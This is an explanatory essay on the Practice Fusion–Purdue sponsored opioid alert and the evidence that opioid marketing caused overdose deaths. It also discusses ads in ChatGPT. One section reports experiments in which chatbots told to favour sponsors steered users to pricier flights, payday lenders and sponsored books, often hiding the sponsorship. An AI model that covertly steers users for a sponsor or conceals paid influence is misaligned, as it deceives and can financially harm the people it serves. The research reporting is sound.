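Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records. It earned money partly by selling drug companies alerts that appeared on the doctor's screen during an appointment. Purdue bought one in 2016. The alert could reach doctors more often than a sales representative could visit, and doctors didn't know who had paid for it. Practice Fusion said it reached roughly 30,000 practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020).

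In January 2020, Practice Fusion admitted taking a kickback from an opioid maker to build one of these alerts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) lists the facts the company conceded. The department's charging document, *Information* (2020), covers the same events and adds details that remain allegations. Both documents call the sponsor "Pharma Co. X," but the department later identified it as Purdue, which admitted the payments in its 2020 plea.

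### From abuse screening to "brand objectives"

The two companies began talking in the autumn of 2013. Early on, they considered using the software to check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioid treatment, including whether they had a history of substance abuse. Such a tool might well have reduced Purdue's sales. The companies dropped the idea and instead developed an alert to increase prescriptions of Purdue's extended-release opioids.

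In April 2014 a colleague warned the Practice Fusion sales representative who handled the account about the legal implications of telling people that a sponsor had "influenced clinical decisions through sponsored money". The colleague wrote that a marketing programme "where a banner can be displayed" did not have the same implications. A month later, according to the charging document, Purdue's chief executive heard about the talks and replied: "The key is understanding how it grows or protects scripts."

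By March 2015 the average dose of Purdue's leading opioid was falling because doctors had become wary of high doses. A Practice Fusion employee attributed their caution mostly to "political pressure", and the company marketed its software as a way to counteract it. In slides for a meeting at Purdue's headquarters that month, Practice Fusion proposed an alert based on the "brand objectives" of Purdue's three extended-release opioids. These objectives included targeting patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous than Purdue's drugs but less profitable for Purdue.

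Practice Fusion's staff then estimated that Purdue would get back between 5.8 and 7.8 times what it paid for the alert. In one version of their model, the alert would add 2,777 patients and about $8.5 million to $11.3 million in opioid revenue, or about $3,000 to $4,000 per patient. Part of the projected value came from keeping patients on a steady dose throughout a two-year programme.

Practice Fusion understood that selling an alert on the basis of such returns was unlawful. The employee who built the model, and later was the only one to earn a commission on the deal, told colleagues, "Don't include the ROI [return on investment] in the proposal." They would explain it to the client in person instead. Another executive wrote that the goal was "to sell it as a study" while getting commercial money to pay for it.

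Purdue was less optimistic. In an internal summary described in the charging document, it forecast that 22,500 patients would switch to extended-release opioids and that it would earn back about twice what it spent. A later estimate lowered the return to 1.31 times. Even that would have covered the $959,700 fee, which came in equal parts from the three brands' marketing budgets.

In a contract that took effect in March 2016, the companies agreed that the project would follow evidence-based guidelines and would not encourage the use of any Purdue product. Yet notes from their first design call defined success as "increased prescriptions" for Purdue's drugs, followed by "APPROPRIATELY". That April a Purdue physician listed concerns about the project, including that it "can not look as if we are causing a change in Rx" (prescriptions).

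### What the doctor saw

The alert went live in July 2016 and had three prompts. The first encouraged the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from zero to ten. If the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, the second suggested a longer questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient's life. The third told the doctor to create a follow-up plan and offered a drop-down menu of treatments.

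The menu listed treatments alphabetically and named no brands. The options included physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery, referral to a specialist and "Opioid Therapy", which mentioned extended-release opioids in brackets. Purdue's marketers had asked for that mention, and Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved it despite having no experience of treating pain or prescribing these drugs.

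Every entry on the menu was a real treatment, so a doctor had no false statement to catch. The software influenced doctors by repeatedly drawing their attention to pain while doing nothing to address the known risk factors for overdose and addiction. It also presented extended-release opioids and much safer treatments as equal options. In March 2016, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had published a guideline recommending non-opioid treatment as the preferred option for chronic pain, and extended-release opioids only for severe, continuous pain in patients who had already taken other opioids daily for at least a week. Staff at both companies read the guideline while designing the alert, but the alert still offered these drugs for milder pain and for patients who had never taken an opioid.

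The alert left out brand names, but Purdue lost little as a result. It had told Practice Fusion that it held 83 percent of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so it stood to gain from almost any growth in that market.

In *Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government's Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification* (2020), the law firm Crowell & Moring suggested that prosecutors had discounted the research the companies cited and relied on studies that favoured their own case. The companies took most of the menu from an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the article warned that it was not clinical guidance, and Purdue added opioids to the menu.

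### The effect on prescribing

By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients. In December, Practice Fusion met Purdue and reported "a general shift" from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. It also reported that only 39 percent of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain, the lowest share for any treatment it analysed. This is weak evidence against the drugs, since the patients who got them may already have been in worse pain, but it gave neither company a medical reason to want more extended-release prescriptions.

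A Purdue lawyer at the meeting pointed out that the alert had not gone through proper legal review and considered pausing it. The Practice Fusion employee who had kept the returns out of the proposal gathered materials for a belated review, but those materials did not explain the alert's commercial purpose. The alert ran until the spring of 2019 and fired more than 230 million times.

Prosecutors alleged that the alert led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions for extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion admitted only that doctors who received the alert prescribed these drugs at a higher rate than doctors who did not. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), the company would have to admit the prosecutors' causal claim only if it broke the agreement.

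That caution is partly justified. Doctors who treat many patients in pain would trigger more alerts, and they would also prescribe more opioids even without the alerts. According to the charging document, a Purdue memo mentioned a test group and a control group of doctors, but prosecutors did not explain how the companies formed the groups.

On a poster for a public symposium, the companies reported that the share of care plans recording opioid therapy fell from 33.1 percent to 20.2 percent. But doctors who received the alerts completed about 4,800 to 6,300 more care plans a month than doctors who did not, so a smaller share could still have meant more patients on opioids. The companies did not report actual prescriptions on the poster, or mention that Purdue's marketing budget had paid for the alert.

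Even on the prosecutors' estimate, 230 million alerts led to only tens of thousands of prescriptions, or fewer than one for every 2,300 alerts. No doctor could have noticed an effect that small in their own practice. Detecting it required adding up the prescriptions across all the practices, which Practice Fusion could do.

### The $145 million resolution

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million: a criminal fine of $25.4 million, forfeiture of the fee from Purdue, and $118.6 million to settle civil claims. The total overstates the penalty for the opioid alert alone, because the civil settlement also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts and a claim that the company had obtained government certification for its software by deception. The civil claims remain allegations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*.

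It was the first criminal case against a vendor of electronic health records. Prosecutors deferred the charges for three years, on condition that Practice Fusion published the underlying documents and had an outside organisation approve any future sponsored alert. The company had told the government several times that it had found nothing troubling, and began cooperating only in 2019, when prosecutors said they were ready to charge it. A former sales executive also pleaded guilty, according to a defence filing in another case, NACDL's *Memorandum in Support of Motion to Exclude Practice Fusion Records* (2021).

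### Sponsored steering

Practice Fusion's alert is a clear case of sponsored steering, which is advice shaped by someone who profits from the choice and shown to a person who takes it as neutral. The alert looked like a routine part of the records software, so doctors had no reason to discount it. They could discount an open advertisement, such as a banner for OxyContin, because they would know that the manufacturer wanted to sell the drug. The colleague who contrasted the alert with a banner in 2014 made much the same distinction.

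Sponsored steering also differs from engagement-driven design. Purdue gained nothing if doctors spent longer in the software, and a prompt that took a few seconds was enough. Similarly, a chatbot could steer a user toward an expensive loan in one short answer, or keep a user talking all night without selling anything. Engagement figures would not reveal the steering, and time limits would not prevent it.

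For premise 4, this means an AI company could profit from harmful use in a second way. The objection about flat-fee subscribers does not apply here, because a sponsor may pay to influence a single choice.

The alert was a simple set of rules with the same menu for everyone, though Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020) treated the scheme as a warning about artificial intelligence in medical decisions. An investigator could read all the rules, but a language model words its advice differently for each user, so an investigator would have to compare many answers to find a consistent bias.

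### Advertising in ChatGPT and its rivals

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free tier and on Go, a cheap subscription. More expensive plans have no ads, and free users can avoid them if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company had launched ads in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) notes that the American pilot reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. It also reports that Google put ads into AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and in eleven more countries by that December.

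OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past responses to ads. It promises "answer independence", meaning that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that ads appear apart from the answer with a label. Advertisers get totals of views and clicks but cannot see conversations. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Google also keep labelled ads visually separate. These ads are open advertising, even when software has picked them to suit a very personal conversation.

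OpenAI has already relaxed its February rule against ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health. The November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) allows some approved American health advertisers, case by case, to promote medical tests, dietary supplements, hospitals and disease awareness campaigns, among other things. Prescription medicines are not on the list. The company still excludes ads from conversations that concern a sensitive health condition of the user or someone close to them, or that show grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The change breaks no promise, because OpenAI said in February that it would expand advertising as its safeguards matured. But where ads can appear now depends more on automated judgements about individual conversations.

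A disease awareness campaign can promote treatment without naming a drug, much as the pain alert did. If ChatGPT shows the campaign as a labelled ad, users can at least see that someone paid for it.

Moving the advertising into the answer would not be technically difficult. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for ads in chatbot responses, describes a tool that rewrites a finished answer to include sponsored content and leaves the underlying model unchanged. A company could therefore truthfully claim that it had not trained its model to favour advertisers and still sell influence over what users read. OpenAI's promise is broader because it covers the answers themselves. But outsiders cannot easily check it, and Practice Fusion's contract with Purdue also included a promise of neutrality.

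Sellers can also influence AI shopping advice that buyers take as neutral, even without paying the AI company. By one estimate, about 23 percent of American consumers made a purchase with AI help in December 2025. Shopping agents, which are AI programs that compare or buy products for a user, favour items in certain positions on a page, and a seller can gain market share by rewriting a product description.

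### Experiments with sponsored instructions

AI models already persuade people about as well as other people do, according to a 2023 analysis of 121 randomised trials cited in Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026). In the best test of what this means for shopping, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of real titles, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20 percent of the time.

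| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

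To calculate the detection score, we take the share of the books each participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, then average it across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero. Fewer than one in four participants noticed any bias when the chatbot was persuading them without labels.

Putting sponsored books first made little difference when the chatbot described every book neutrally. People responded to the wording, so a promise to keep advertisers out of the answer matters far more than where ads appear on the screen. With labels, sponsored choices fell only from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly, but their caveats about the other books best predicted whether people chose a sponsored one. Similarly, the pain alert worked partly by omitting information about the alternatives.

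The experiment shows that participants were steered but does not show that they were harmed. The sponsored books were selected at random, so participants who took one may have been just as happy with it as with another book. When the researchers offered a dollar in exchange for the book, participants in every group were about equally likely to keep it. After they learned what had happened, the share who kept it fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Salvi and colleagues caution that they tested one cheap product in a single session.

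Wu, Liu and colleagues' *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026) shows a plainer cost to the user. They gave 23 models the role of a travel assistant and suggested, but did not require, that it favour certain airlines. The assistant then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the models chose the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. When users had already asked to book another airline and a model brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, it often failed to mention the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 left it out 89 percent of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98 percent. A model that seldom recommends the sponsored flight may therefore still fail to disclose the sponsorship when it does promote one.

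Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on twelve models, ten of which anyone can download. Those ten recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1 percent. This is encouraging, but it depends on a user suspecting that something is wrong. In another test, the researchers told the models to promote payday lenders, and a user described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, recommended a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the downloadable models did so in almost 96 percent of trials.

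Most of these models now have successors, and the exact rates will have changed. The experiments also show only what models do when told to favour a sponsor, so they are not evidence that OpenAI, Google or Microsoft gives such instructions.

These companies also have a commercial reason not to sell influence over their assistants' answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* argues that users return to an assistant because they trust it, so a company that can show what influences its answers protects its business. This restrains a company only if users can find out that it has sold such influence. Practice Fusion ran its alert for almost three years, and most participants in the book experiment noticed nothing.

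### Kickback law stops at health care

Prosecutors could charge Practice Fusion under the Anti-Kickback Statute, which makes it a crime to take payment for recommending goods or services that a federal health programme may pay for. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, had paid for some of the opioids. The statute might also apply to a chatbot company that took money to recommend a drug Medicare covers. It would not apply if the company took money to recommend a flight, a payday loan or a companionship app, and no general law against kickbacks covers chatbots.

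The nearest substitute is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. Wu and colleagues point out that the commission's guidance treats a ranking as deceptive if it looks objective but depends on undisclosed payments. That would cover much sponsored steering. But a company can usually avoid deceiving people by disclosing the payment, whereas kickback law prohibits the payment itself. When Salvi and colleagues warned people about the promotion, more than half still chose a sponsored book.

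## Whether opioid marketing caused deaths

Premise 3, that promotion caused extra harm, depends on how many people would have lived if Purdue had promoted OxyContin less. That number is hard to estimate because Purdue launched the drug nationwide in 1996. A staggered launch, which is common for software, would have let researchers compare states that had the drug with states that didn't yet. Other factors could also have contributed to the rise in deaths. The American Pain Society campaigned for doctors to treat pain as the "fifth vital sign" and check it as routinely as a pulse, and other companies were selling opioids too.

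Comparing overdose deaths in areas with many opioid prescriptions and areas with few can mislead in either direction. Doctors may prescribe more opioids where more people are in pain or out of work, and overdoses might have risen in those places anyway, which would make opioids look deadlier than they are. The comparison could also make opioids look less deadly than they are. *A Manufactured Tragedy* (Arteaga and Barone, 2023) found that areas with higher incomes tended to receive more opioids, and people in richer areas may be less likely to die of an overdose for other reasons. Researchers therefore looked for places that got less OxyContin promotion for reasons unrelated to their residents' health.

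### The triplicate states in Purdue's launch plan

When OxyContin came out, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas had triplicate programmes, which required doctors to write prescriptions for tightly controlled drugs on a three-part form. The doctor kept one part, and the pharmacy kept another and sent the third to a state agency that looked for irregular prescribing. Doctors had to buy the forms, and many never did. In California in 2001, more than 40 percent of physicians had not requested any, so they could not have prescribed OxyContin.

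In 1995 the research firm Groups Plus held focus groups with doctors for Purdue. Doctors in triplicate states disliked the paperwork and did not want to give the government "any ammunition to question their medical protocols". Only a few thought they would ever prescribe OxyContin. Groups Plus concluded that sales in these states would probably be too small to justify a separate marketing effort, and that "the product should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states". Purdue's launch plan also described the forms as a barrier. The company's 1999 budget set aside $750,000 for a programme to "impact the regulatory environment" in triplicate states.

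Economists learned of this only because states had investigated and sued Purdue. For *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (2021), Alpert, Evans and colleagues used public records requests in Florida, Washington and West Virginia to obtain the focus group report, the launch plan and seven years of marketing budgets. Earlier research had already found that triplicate forms reduced prescribing. The documents showed that the forms had probably also influenced where Purdue promoted its new drug, which gave the researchers the comparison they needed. Their study later entered litigation itself, and a copy of the 2019 working paper carries a trial exhibit number from San Francisco's suit against Purdue and other companies.

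### The difference-in-differences estimate

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed group. Suppose overdose deaths rise from 4 to 10 per 100,000 people in the more exposed states and from 5 to 7 in the less exposed states. The increases are 6 and 2, so the estimated effect is 4 deaths per 100,000. The groups can start at different levels, but they must be on parallel paths, meaning that deaths would have changed by the same amount in both groups if neither had been more exposed.

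Alpert and colleagues estimated a version of this with a separate effect for each year:

yₛₜ = αₛ + γₜ + Σₖ βₖ · Nₛ · Dₖₜ + εₛₜ

- yₛₜ is the number of overdose deaths per 100,000 people in state s in year t.
- αₛ is a constant for each state. It accounts for lasting differences between states, such as a long-standing heroin problem.
- γₜ is a constant for each year. It accounts for anything that affected all states equally, such as a national change in attitudes to pain.
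- Nₛ is 1 if the state had no triplicate programme in 1996 and 0 if it had one. It stays the same after the programmes end.
- Dₖₜ is 1 when t is the year k and 0 otherwise, so each year gets its own effect.
- βₖ is the effect for year k. It measures how much the gap between the two groups had changed since 1995.
- εₛₜ is the variation that the other terms leave unexplained.

βₖ was close to zero from 1983 to 1995, as it should be if the two groups were on parallel paths before the 1996 launch.

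After the launch, the triplicate states received much less OxyContin than the other states, which received more than 2.5 times as much per person in 2000. Shipments of hydrocodone, the opioid in Vicodin, were nearly identical in the two groups throughout. The forms did not cover most hydrocodone products at the time, so this suggests that people in the triplicate states were in no less pain and that their doctors were not wary of opioids in general.

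Before 1996, overdose death rates were higher in the triplicate states than in other states, partly because of cocaine, but within a few years of the launch they were lower. The estimated effect on the other states grew from 0.28 deaths per 100,000 people in 1997 to 2.20 in 2002 and 11.32 in 2017. A slow start is plausible because Purdue doubled its sales force between 1996 and 2001, and it can take years for someone to go from a first prescription to a fatal overdose. Until 2010, prescription opioid deaths accounted for almost all of the gap. Heroin and then fentanyl widened it later.

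From 1996 to 2017, the states without triplicate programmes averaged 12.32 overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year. Alpert and colleagues estimate that this rate would have been 4.21 (34 percent) lower if these states had had triplicate programmes at the time of the launch. For deaths involving opioids, they estimate that the rate would have been 3.16 (45 percent) lower than the actual 6.98. The 2019 working paper had similar estimates of 36 and 44 percent, according to NBER's *Tighter Prescription Regulations Limited the Rise of Opioid Use* (2020).

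These figures are for a country with less OxyContin, since even the triplicate states got some. Alpert and colleagues also estimated what would have happened with none, and attributed 79 percent of the rise in the overdose death rate since 1996 to the drug's introduction and marketing. That estimate is much less reliable because they had no state without OxyContin to check it against.

### Ruling out the forms, chance and despair

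Indiana and Michigan provide evidence against the idea that the forms saved lives on their own by teaching doctors to be careful. Both states had triplicate programmes until 1994, two years before the launch, and in 1995 their doctors still prescribed about as little oxycodone as doctors in the five triplicate states. Yet overdose deaths in Indiana and Michigan rose almost exactly as they did in states that had never used the forms.

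The five triplicate states, however, kept their advantage even though all of them had dropped their programmes by 2004. Alpert and colleagues think marketing is the reason. Purdue sent its representatives mainly to doctors who already prescribed a lot, so a state that started with few heavy prescribers kept getting fewer visits. Federal data on payments to doctors, such as meals and travel, fit this explanation. Between 2013 and 2016, payments related to OxyContin were 44 to 71 percent higher per person in states without triplicate programmes in 1996.

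With only five states in the less exposed group, a gap could also arise by chance. To test this, the researchers repeatedly picked five of the other states at random, treated them as triplicate states, and estimated the effect again. None of these random groups produced a gap as large as the real one in any of the three periods the study covers. Before 1996, the growth in deaths in the five actual triplicate states was not unusual.

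A third explanation, that the triplicate states escaped some broader social decline, does not fit the evidence. Such a decline should have produced the same pattern in suicides and deaths from alcohol-related liver disease as in overdoses. But on both measures, triplicate and other states were already diverging before 1996, and the trends did not change after OxyContin arrived. The results also held when the researchers compared only the largest states, only urban counties, or only states with some kind of prescription monitoring, and when they left out each state in turn.

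### Where the triplicate study is weak

None of these checks can rule out that something else happened to the same five states at about the same time. The researchers also don't have figures for Purdue's marketing in each state in 1996. They rely instead on a recommendation to avoid the triplicate states and on payment data from 17 years later.

It is not even certain which states Purdue meant. Arteaga and Barone point out that its launch plan and its 1996 budget both mention nine triplicate states. A sales specialist at another opioid company, Mallinckrodt, also listed nine in an email, adding Hawaii, Indiana, Michigan and Rhode Island to the usual five. Alpert and colleagues noticed one of the references to nine states and considered it a mistake, or perhaps a looser count of every state with paper-based monitoring. The choice affects the results:

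| Period | Main estimate, five triplicate states | Comparison within regions, five states | Comparison within regions, nine states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 3.2 |

The numbers are extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year in the states without triplicate programmes. The last two columns also adjust for population differences such as age and education. Comparing states within the same region helps to rule out regional causes, such as fentanyl arriving earlier in some parts of the country. It also makes the estimate for the latest period much smaller. Counting nine states reduces the estimates by another third or more. The estimates for the two later periods remain statistically significant, but the one for 1996–2000 does not.

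Moving the extra four states into the less exposed group made the gap smaller. If Purdue had held back in all nine states, and if this saved lives, the gap should have grown. Either Purdue promoted OxyContin normally in those four states, or holding back protected people less than the main estimate implies. The argument that marketing, rather than paperwork, explains the gap depends on Purdue having treated Indiana and Michigan like any other state in 1996. The payment data support that assumption, but only for 2013 to 2016.

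Kaestner (2023), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis Reexamined*, goes further and argues that conceptual and empirical problems leave the study "largely uninformative about the role of OxyContin". This seems too harsh, because it is difficult to think of another cause that would have reduced shipments of OxyContin but not hydrocodone in these states, and then slowed the growth of overdoses but not of suicides. Kaestner singles out the 79 percent figure, and scepticism about that is easier to share.

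For premise 3, the main limitation is that the study does not separate the effect of the marketing from the effect of the pill itself. The comparison with Indiana and Michigan only helps to separate the effect of the marketing from that of the forms. A strong opioid that anyone could crush and snort might have spread to some extent without any sales visits. The study also does not estimate the drug's benefits, such as how much pain OxyContin would have relieved for patients in the triplicate states who may have gone without it.

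### Places with many cancer patients

Arteaga and Barone found a different comparison in Purdue documents from suits in Kentucky, Oklahoma, Massachusetts and Ohio. Before OxyContin, Purdue's main product for severe pain was MS Contin, a slow-release morphine pill used mostly by cancer patients. The company expected cheaper generic versions in 1996, so it planned to move those patients to OxyContin and then expand into the much larger market for other kinds of pain.

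Under Purdue's launch plan, oncologists would start cancer patients on OxyContin and refer them back to their family doctors, whose growing comfort with the drug "will enable the expansion of use in chronic non-malignant pain patients". Purdue also began with the 25,000 pharmacies that already stocked MS Contin, since they had the paperwork for tightly controlled drugs. People with back pain or arthritis were therefore more likely to encounter OxyContin early if they lived in a place with many cancer patients. Purdue later focused on heavy prescribers, which kept OxyContin use higher in these places.

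The researchers divided the country into commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work, and studied the 590 zones with more than 25,000 residents. They used the cancer death rate in 1994–1996 to represent the market Purdue started from. They then combined it with federal records of opioid shipments and with death certificates, in two steps:

Change in opioid supply = φ · cancer death rate in 1994–1996 + controls + error

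Change in overdose deaths = β · predicted change in opioid supply + controls + error

The first step of this instrumental variable method uses each zone's earlier cancer rate to predict how much its opioid supply would grow. The second step relates overdose deaths to that predicted growth, excluding growth that came from local unemployment or anything else. The result, β, is the effect of one extra dose per person on the death rate. This result is valid only if the earlier cancer rate had no connection with later overdose trends except through opioids. Both steps compare zones within the same state and year, so differences in state law cannot explain the results.

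Zones at the 95th percentile of the cancer ranking received 1.96 more doses per person than zones at the 5th percentile. Arteaga and Barone equate this difference with 64 percent of the growth in prescription opioids from 1999 to 2018. An increase of about five doses per person, the difference between a zone with a fairly low supply and one with a fairly high supply, raised deaths from prescription opioids by 89 percent and deaths from all opioids by 39 percent. They estimate the total at about 200,000 deaths.

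Places with more cancer have older populations, but poorer general health does not seem to explain their extra overdose deaths. Before 1996, overdose deaths were rising no faster there than elsewhere. Death rates from stroke and similar diseases, which also reflect poor health, did not predict where opioids would go. The extra overdose deaths occurred among people under 55, whereas cancer kills mostly older people, so the victims were generally younger people in the same communities rather than the cancer patients.

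A simple comparison of opioid supply and deaths, without the cancer step, gives a smaller effect. If poverty and pain were inflating the link between prescriptions and deaths, we would expect the simple comparison to give a larger effect.

The connection to marketing is the weaker part of the argument. Records of sales visits in Massachusetts from 2007 to 2011 do show more visits in counties that had had more cancer deaths. Nationally, between 2013 and 2018, opioids made up a much larger share of drug company payments to doctors in the zones with the most cancer. Yet a family doctor who had seen cancer patients do well on strong opioids might have prescribed them to others without any encouragement from Purdue, which was counting on doctors to do this. The method also covers all prescription opioids, including those of competitors that copied Purdue's approach.

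Cancer rates predicted growth in opioid supply at least as well in the five triplicate states as elsewhere. Arteaga and Barone take this as a sign that drug companies did not give up on markets as big as California and Texas. Purdue may therefore have neglected the triplicate states less than its focus group report suggests.

Still, the two studies have different weaknesses. An unusual event in five states would not affect a comparison of zones within each state, and a hidden link between cancer and drug use would not explain why the triplicate states did better. Both studies point to many additional deaths, so they are more convincing together than either alone.

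Later work has mostly applied these two comparisons to other kinds of harm. Arteaga and Barone had already linked higher opioid supply to more people receiving disability benefits and food assistance. Arteaga, Barone and Claassen (2025), in *Demographic Divergence*, found that by 2020 the population had grown more slowly in the more exposed areas, particularly among people aged 18 to 44. Buckles, Evans and Lieber used differences between states in exposure to opioid marketing to estimate that 1.5 million fewer children would have lived apart from a parent in 2015 if drug use had stayed at its 1996 level. Powell applied the triplicate comparison to employment. These studies show how far the harm may have spread, but because they reuse the same sources of variation, they do not independently confirm that marketing caused it.

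### Payments to doctors and deaths in their counties

Hadland, Rivera-Aguirre and colleagues (2019) measured marketing directly in *Association of Pharmaceutical Industry Marketing of Opioid Products With Mortality*, using the federal database in which drug companies must report payments to doctors. Between August 2013 and December 2015, companies made 434,754 opioid-related payments, totaling $39.7 million, to 67,507 doctors. The researchers compared marketing in each county with overdose deaths a year later, adjusting for age, income, unemployment and other characteristics.

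The study measured marketing in three ways. Deaths were 18 percent higher for each increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between counties) in the number of payments per person, 12 percent higher for the same increase in the number of doctors paid, and 9 percent higher for the amount of money. A company may therefore get more from many cheap lunches than from a few large fees. Counties with more marketing also had more opioid prescriptions, which accounted for part of the link with deaths.

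This study is much weaker evidence of cause and effect than the other two. Purdue sent its representatives to the heaviest prescribers, so a county with many opioid prescriptions would attract more payments even if the payments had no effect. The one-year delay between marketing and deaths doesn't remove this problem, since a heavy prescriber in 2013 was probably still one in 2014.

Hadland and colleagues also counted deaths from synthetic opioids as prescription opioid deaths. Synthetic opioids include fentanyl, and illegally made fentanyl was spreading fast in those years. The Northeast had both the most marketing per person and the highest death rate, and the researchers did not adjust for region. Some of the link between marketing and deaths could therefore come from where dealers were selling fentanyl.

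Studies of individual doctors measure the effect of marketing more directly. Alpert and colleagues cite two that found that drug company promotion increases prescribing. Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021) examined payments to doctors in Medicare's prescription drug programme, and Agha and Zeltzer studied how payments influence the spread of new drugs among doctors who know each other. Similarly, Purdue itself found that heavy prescribers wrote about a quarter fewer OxyContin prescriptions when sales visits stopped.

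More prescriptions do not necessarily mean more deaths, so the argument also needs evidence that increasing the supply of opioids increases deaths. Powell, Pacula and Taylor (2020), also cited by Alpert and colleagues, found that when Medicare began to pay for more opioids, more of the drugs reached people who had not been prescribed them, and more people died of overdoses. Together, the two sets of evidence support premise 3 without relying on the events of 1996. They do not show how many deaths marketing caused, because doctors who respond to promotion may have different patients from doctors who prescribed more because of Medicare.

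### Despair as a rival explanation

The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton have proposed a different cause. In articles from 2015 and 2017, they grouped overdoses with suicides and alcohol-related deaths as "deaths of despair" and argued that worsening economic and cultural conditions may have driven all three. On this view, people in declining communities would have sought escape anyway, and opioids happened to be available.

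In 2019, Christopher Ruhm tested whether economic conditions drove the growth in overdose deaths since 1999. According to Alpert and colleagues, his results pointed instead to greater access to opioids as a major driver. Other tests of the economy's role have had mixed results. Arteaga and Barone checked whether job losses from Chinese imports, the 2001 recession or earlier unemployment could account for their findings, and none did.

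Arteaga and Barone also found that a greater supply of opioids had no effect on suicides and at most a small effect on deaths from alcohol-related liver disease. Opioid marketing is therefore a poor explanation for the rise in these other deaths, and despair may well be part of the reason. Even among white Americans aged 45 to 54, the group Case and Deaton focused on, Alpert and colleagues attribute to OxyContin only about a third of the rise in deaths from all causes since 1998.

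Both explanations can be true. Someone who has lost a job may be more likely to become addicted once a doctor has prescribed a strong opioid, and less likely to get treatment. Premise 3 can be true even if marketing was not the only cause. It would be false only if about as many people would have died without the marketing, and the evidence on access makes that hard to believe.

### The 2010 pill and the shift to heroin

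If promotion and a crushable pill caused deaths, one might expect a pill that was harder to crush to prevent some. Purdue's sales fell after it switched to such a pill in August 2010, but its sales figures don't record what former customers took instead.

Several researchers concluded that many people who had misused the original OxyContin turned to heroin after Purdue replaced it. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) found that heroin deaths began to rise faster within a month of the replacement, and rose more in places where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) found a larger rise in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common. Fentanyl deaths later increased faster in these states as well, once dealers were mixing fentanyl into heroin. If these studies are right, the original marketing continued to cause deaths years after Purdue had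 withdrawn the product it promoted.

*The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth, 2021) disputes this. It uses a federal database of every pain pill shipped in the United States from 2006 to 2014, which became public after *The Washington Post* won a court order during the opioid litigation in Ohio. Unlike earlier data, the database identifies the manufacturer, so Zhang and Guth could separate OxyContin from the generic oxycodone pills sold by other companies. OxyContin made up only 3 percent of oxycodone pills between 2006 and 2012, or about 20 percent after adjusting for its higher strength.

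The study compared metropolitan areas by how much OxyContin and how much generic oxycodone people had misused before the switch, estimated from local sales and state surveys of drug misuse. In areas with high OxyContin misuse, generic oxycodone made up for about 68 percent of the fall in OxyContin sales, so most users who wanted a pill they could crush had apparently found another one.

Heroin deaths later rose in areas with more generic oxycodone. An area one standard deviation higher in exposure to generics had an increase in heroin deaths by 2012 equal to 40.8 percent of the 2009 level. Exposure to OxyContin predicted no such increase. When Zhang and Guth left generic oxycodone out of the analysis, OxyContin appeared to be responsible, as in the earlier studies. They concluded that the new pill had no overall effect on deaths from heroin or from opioids in general.

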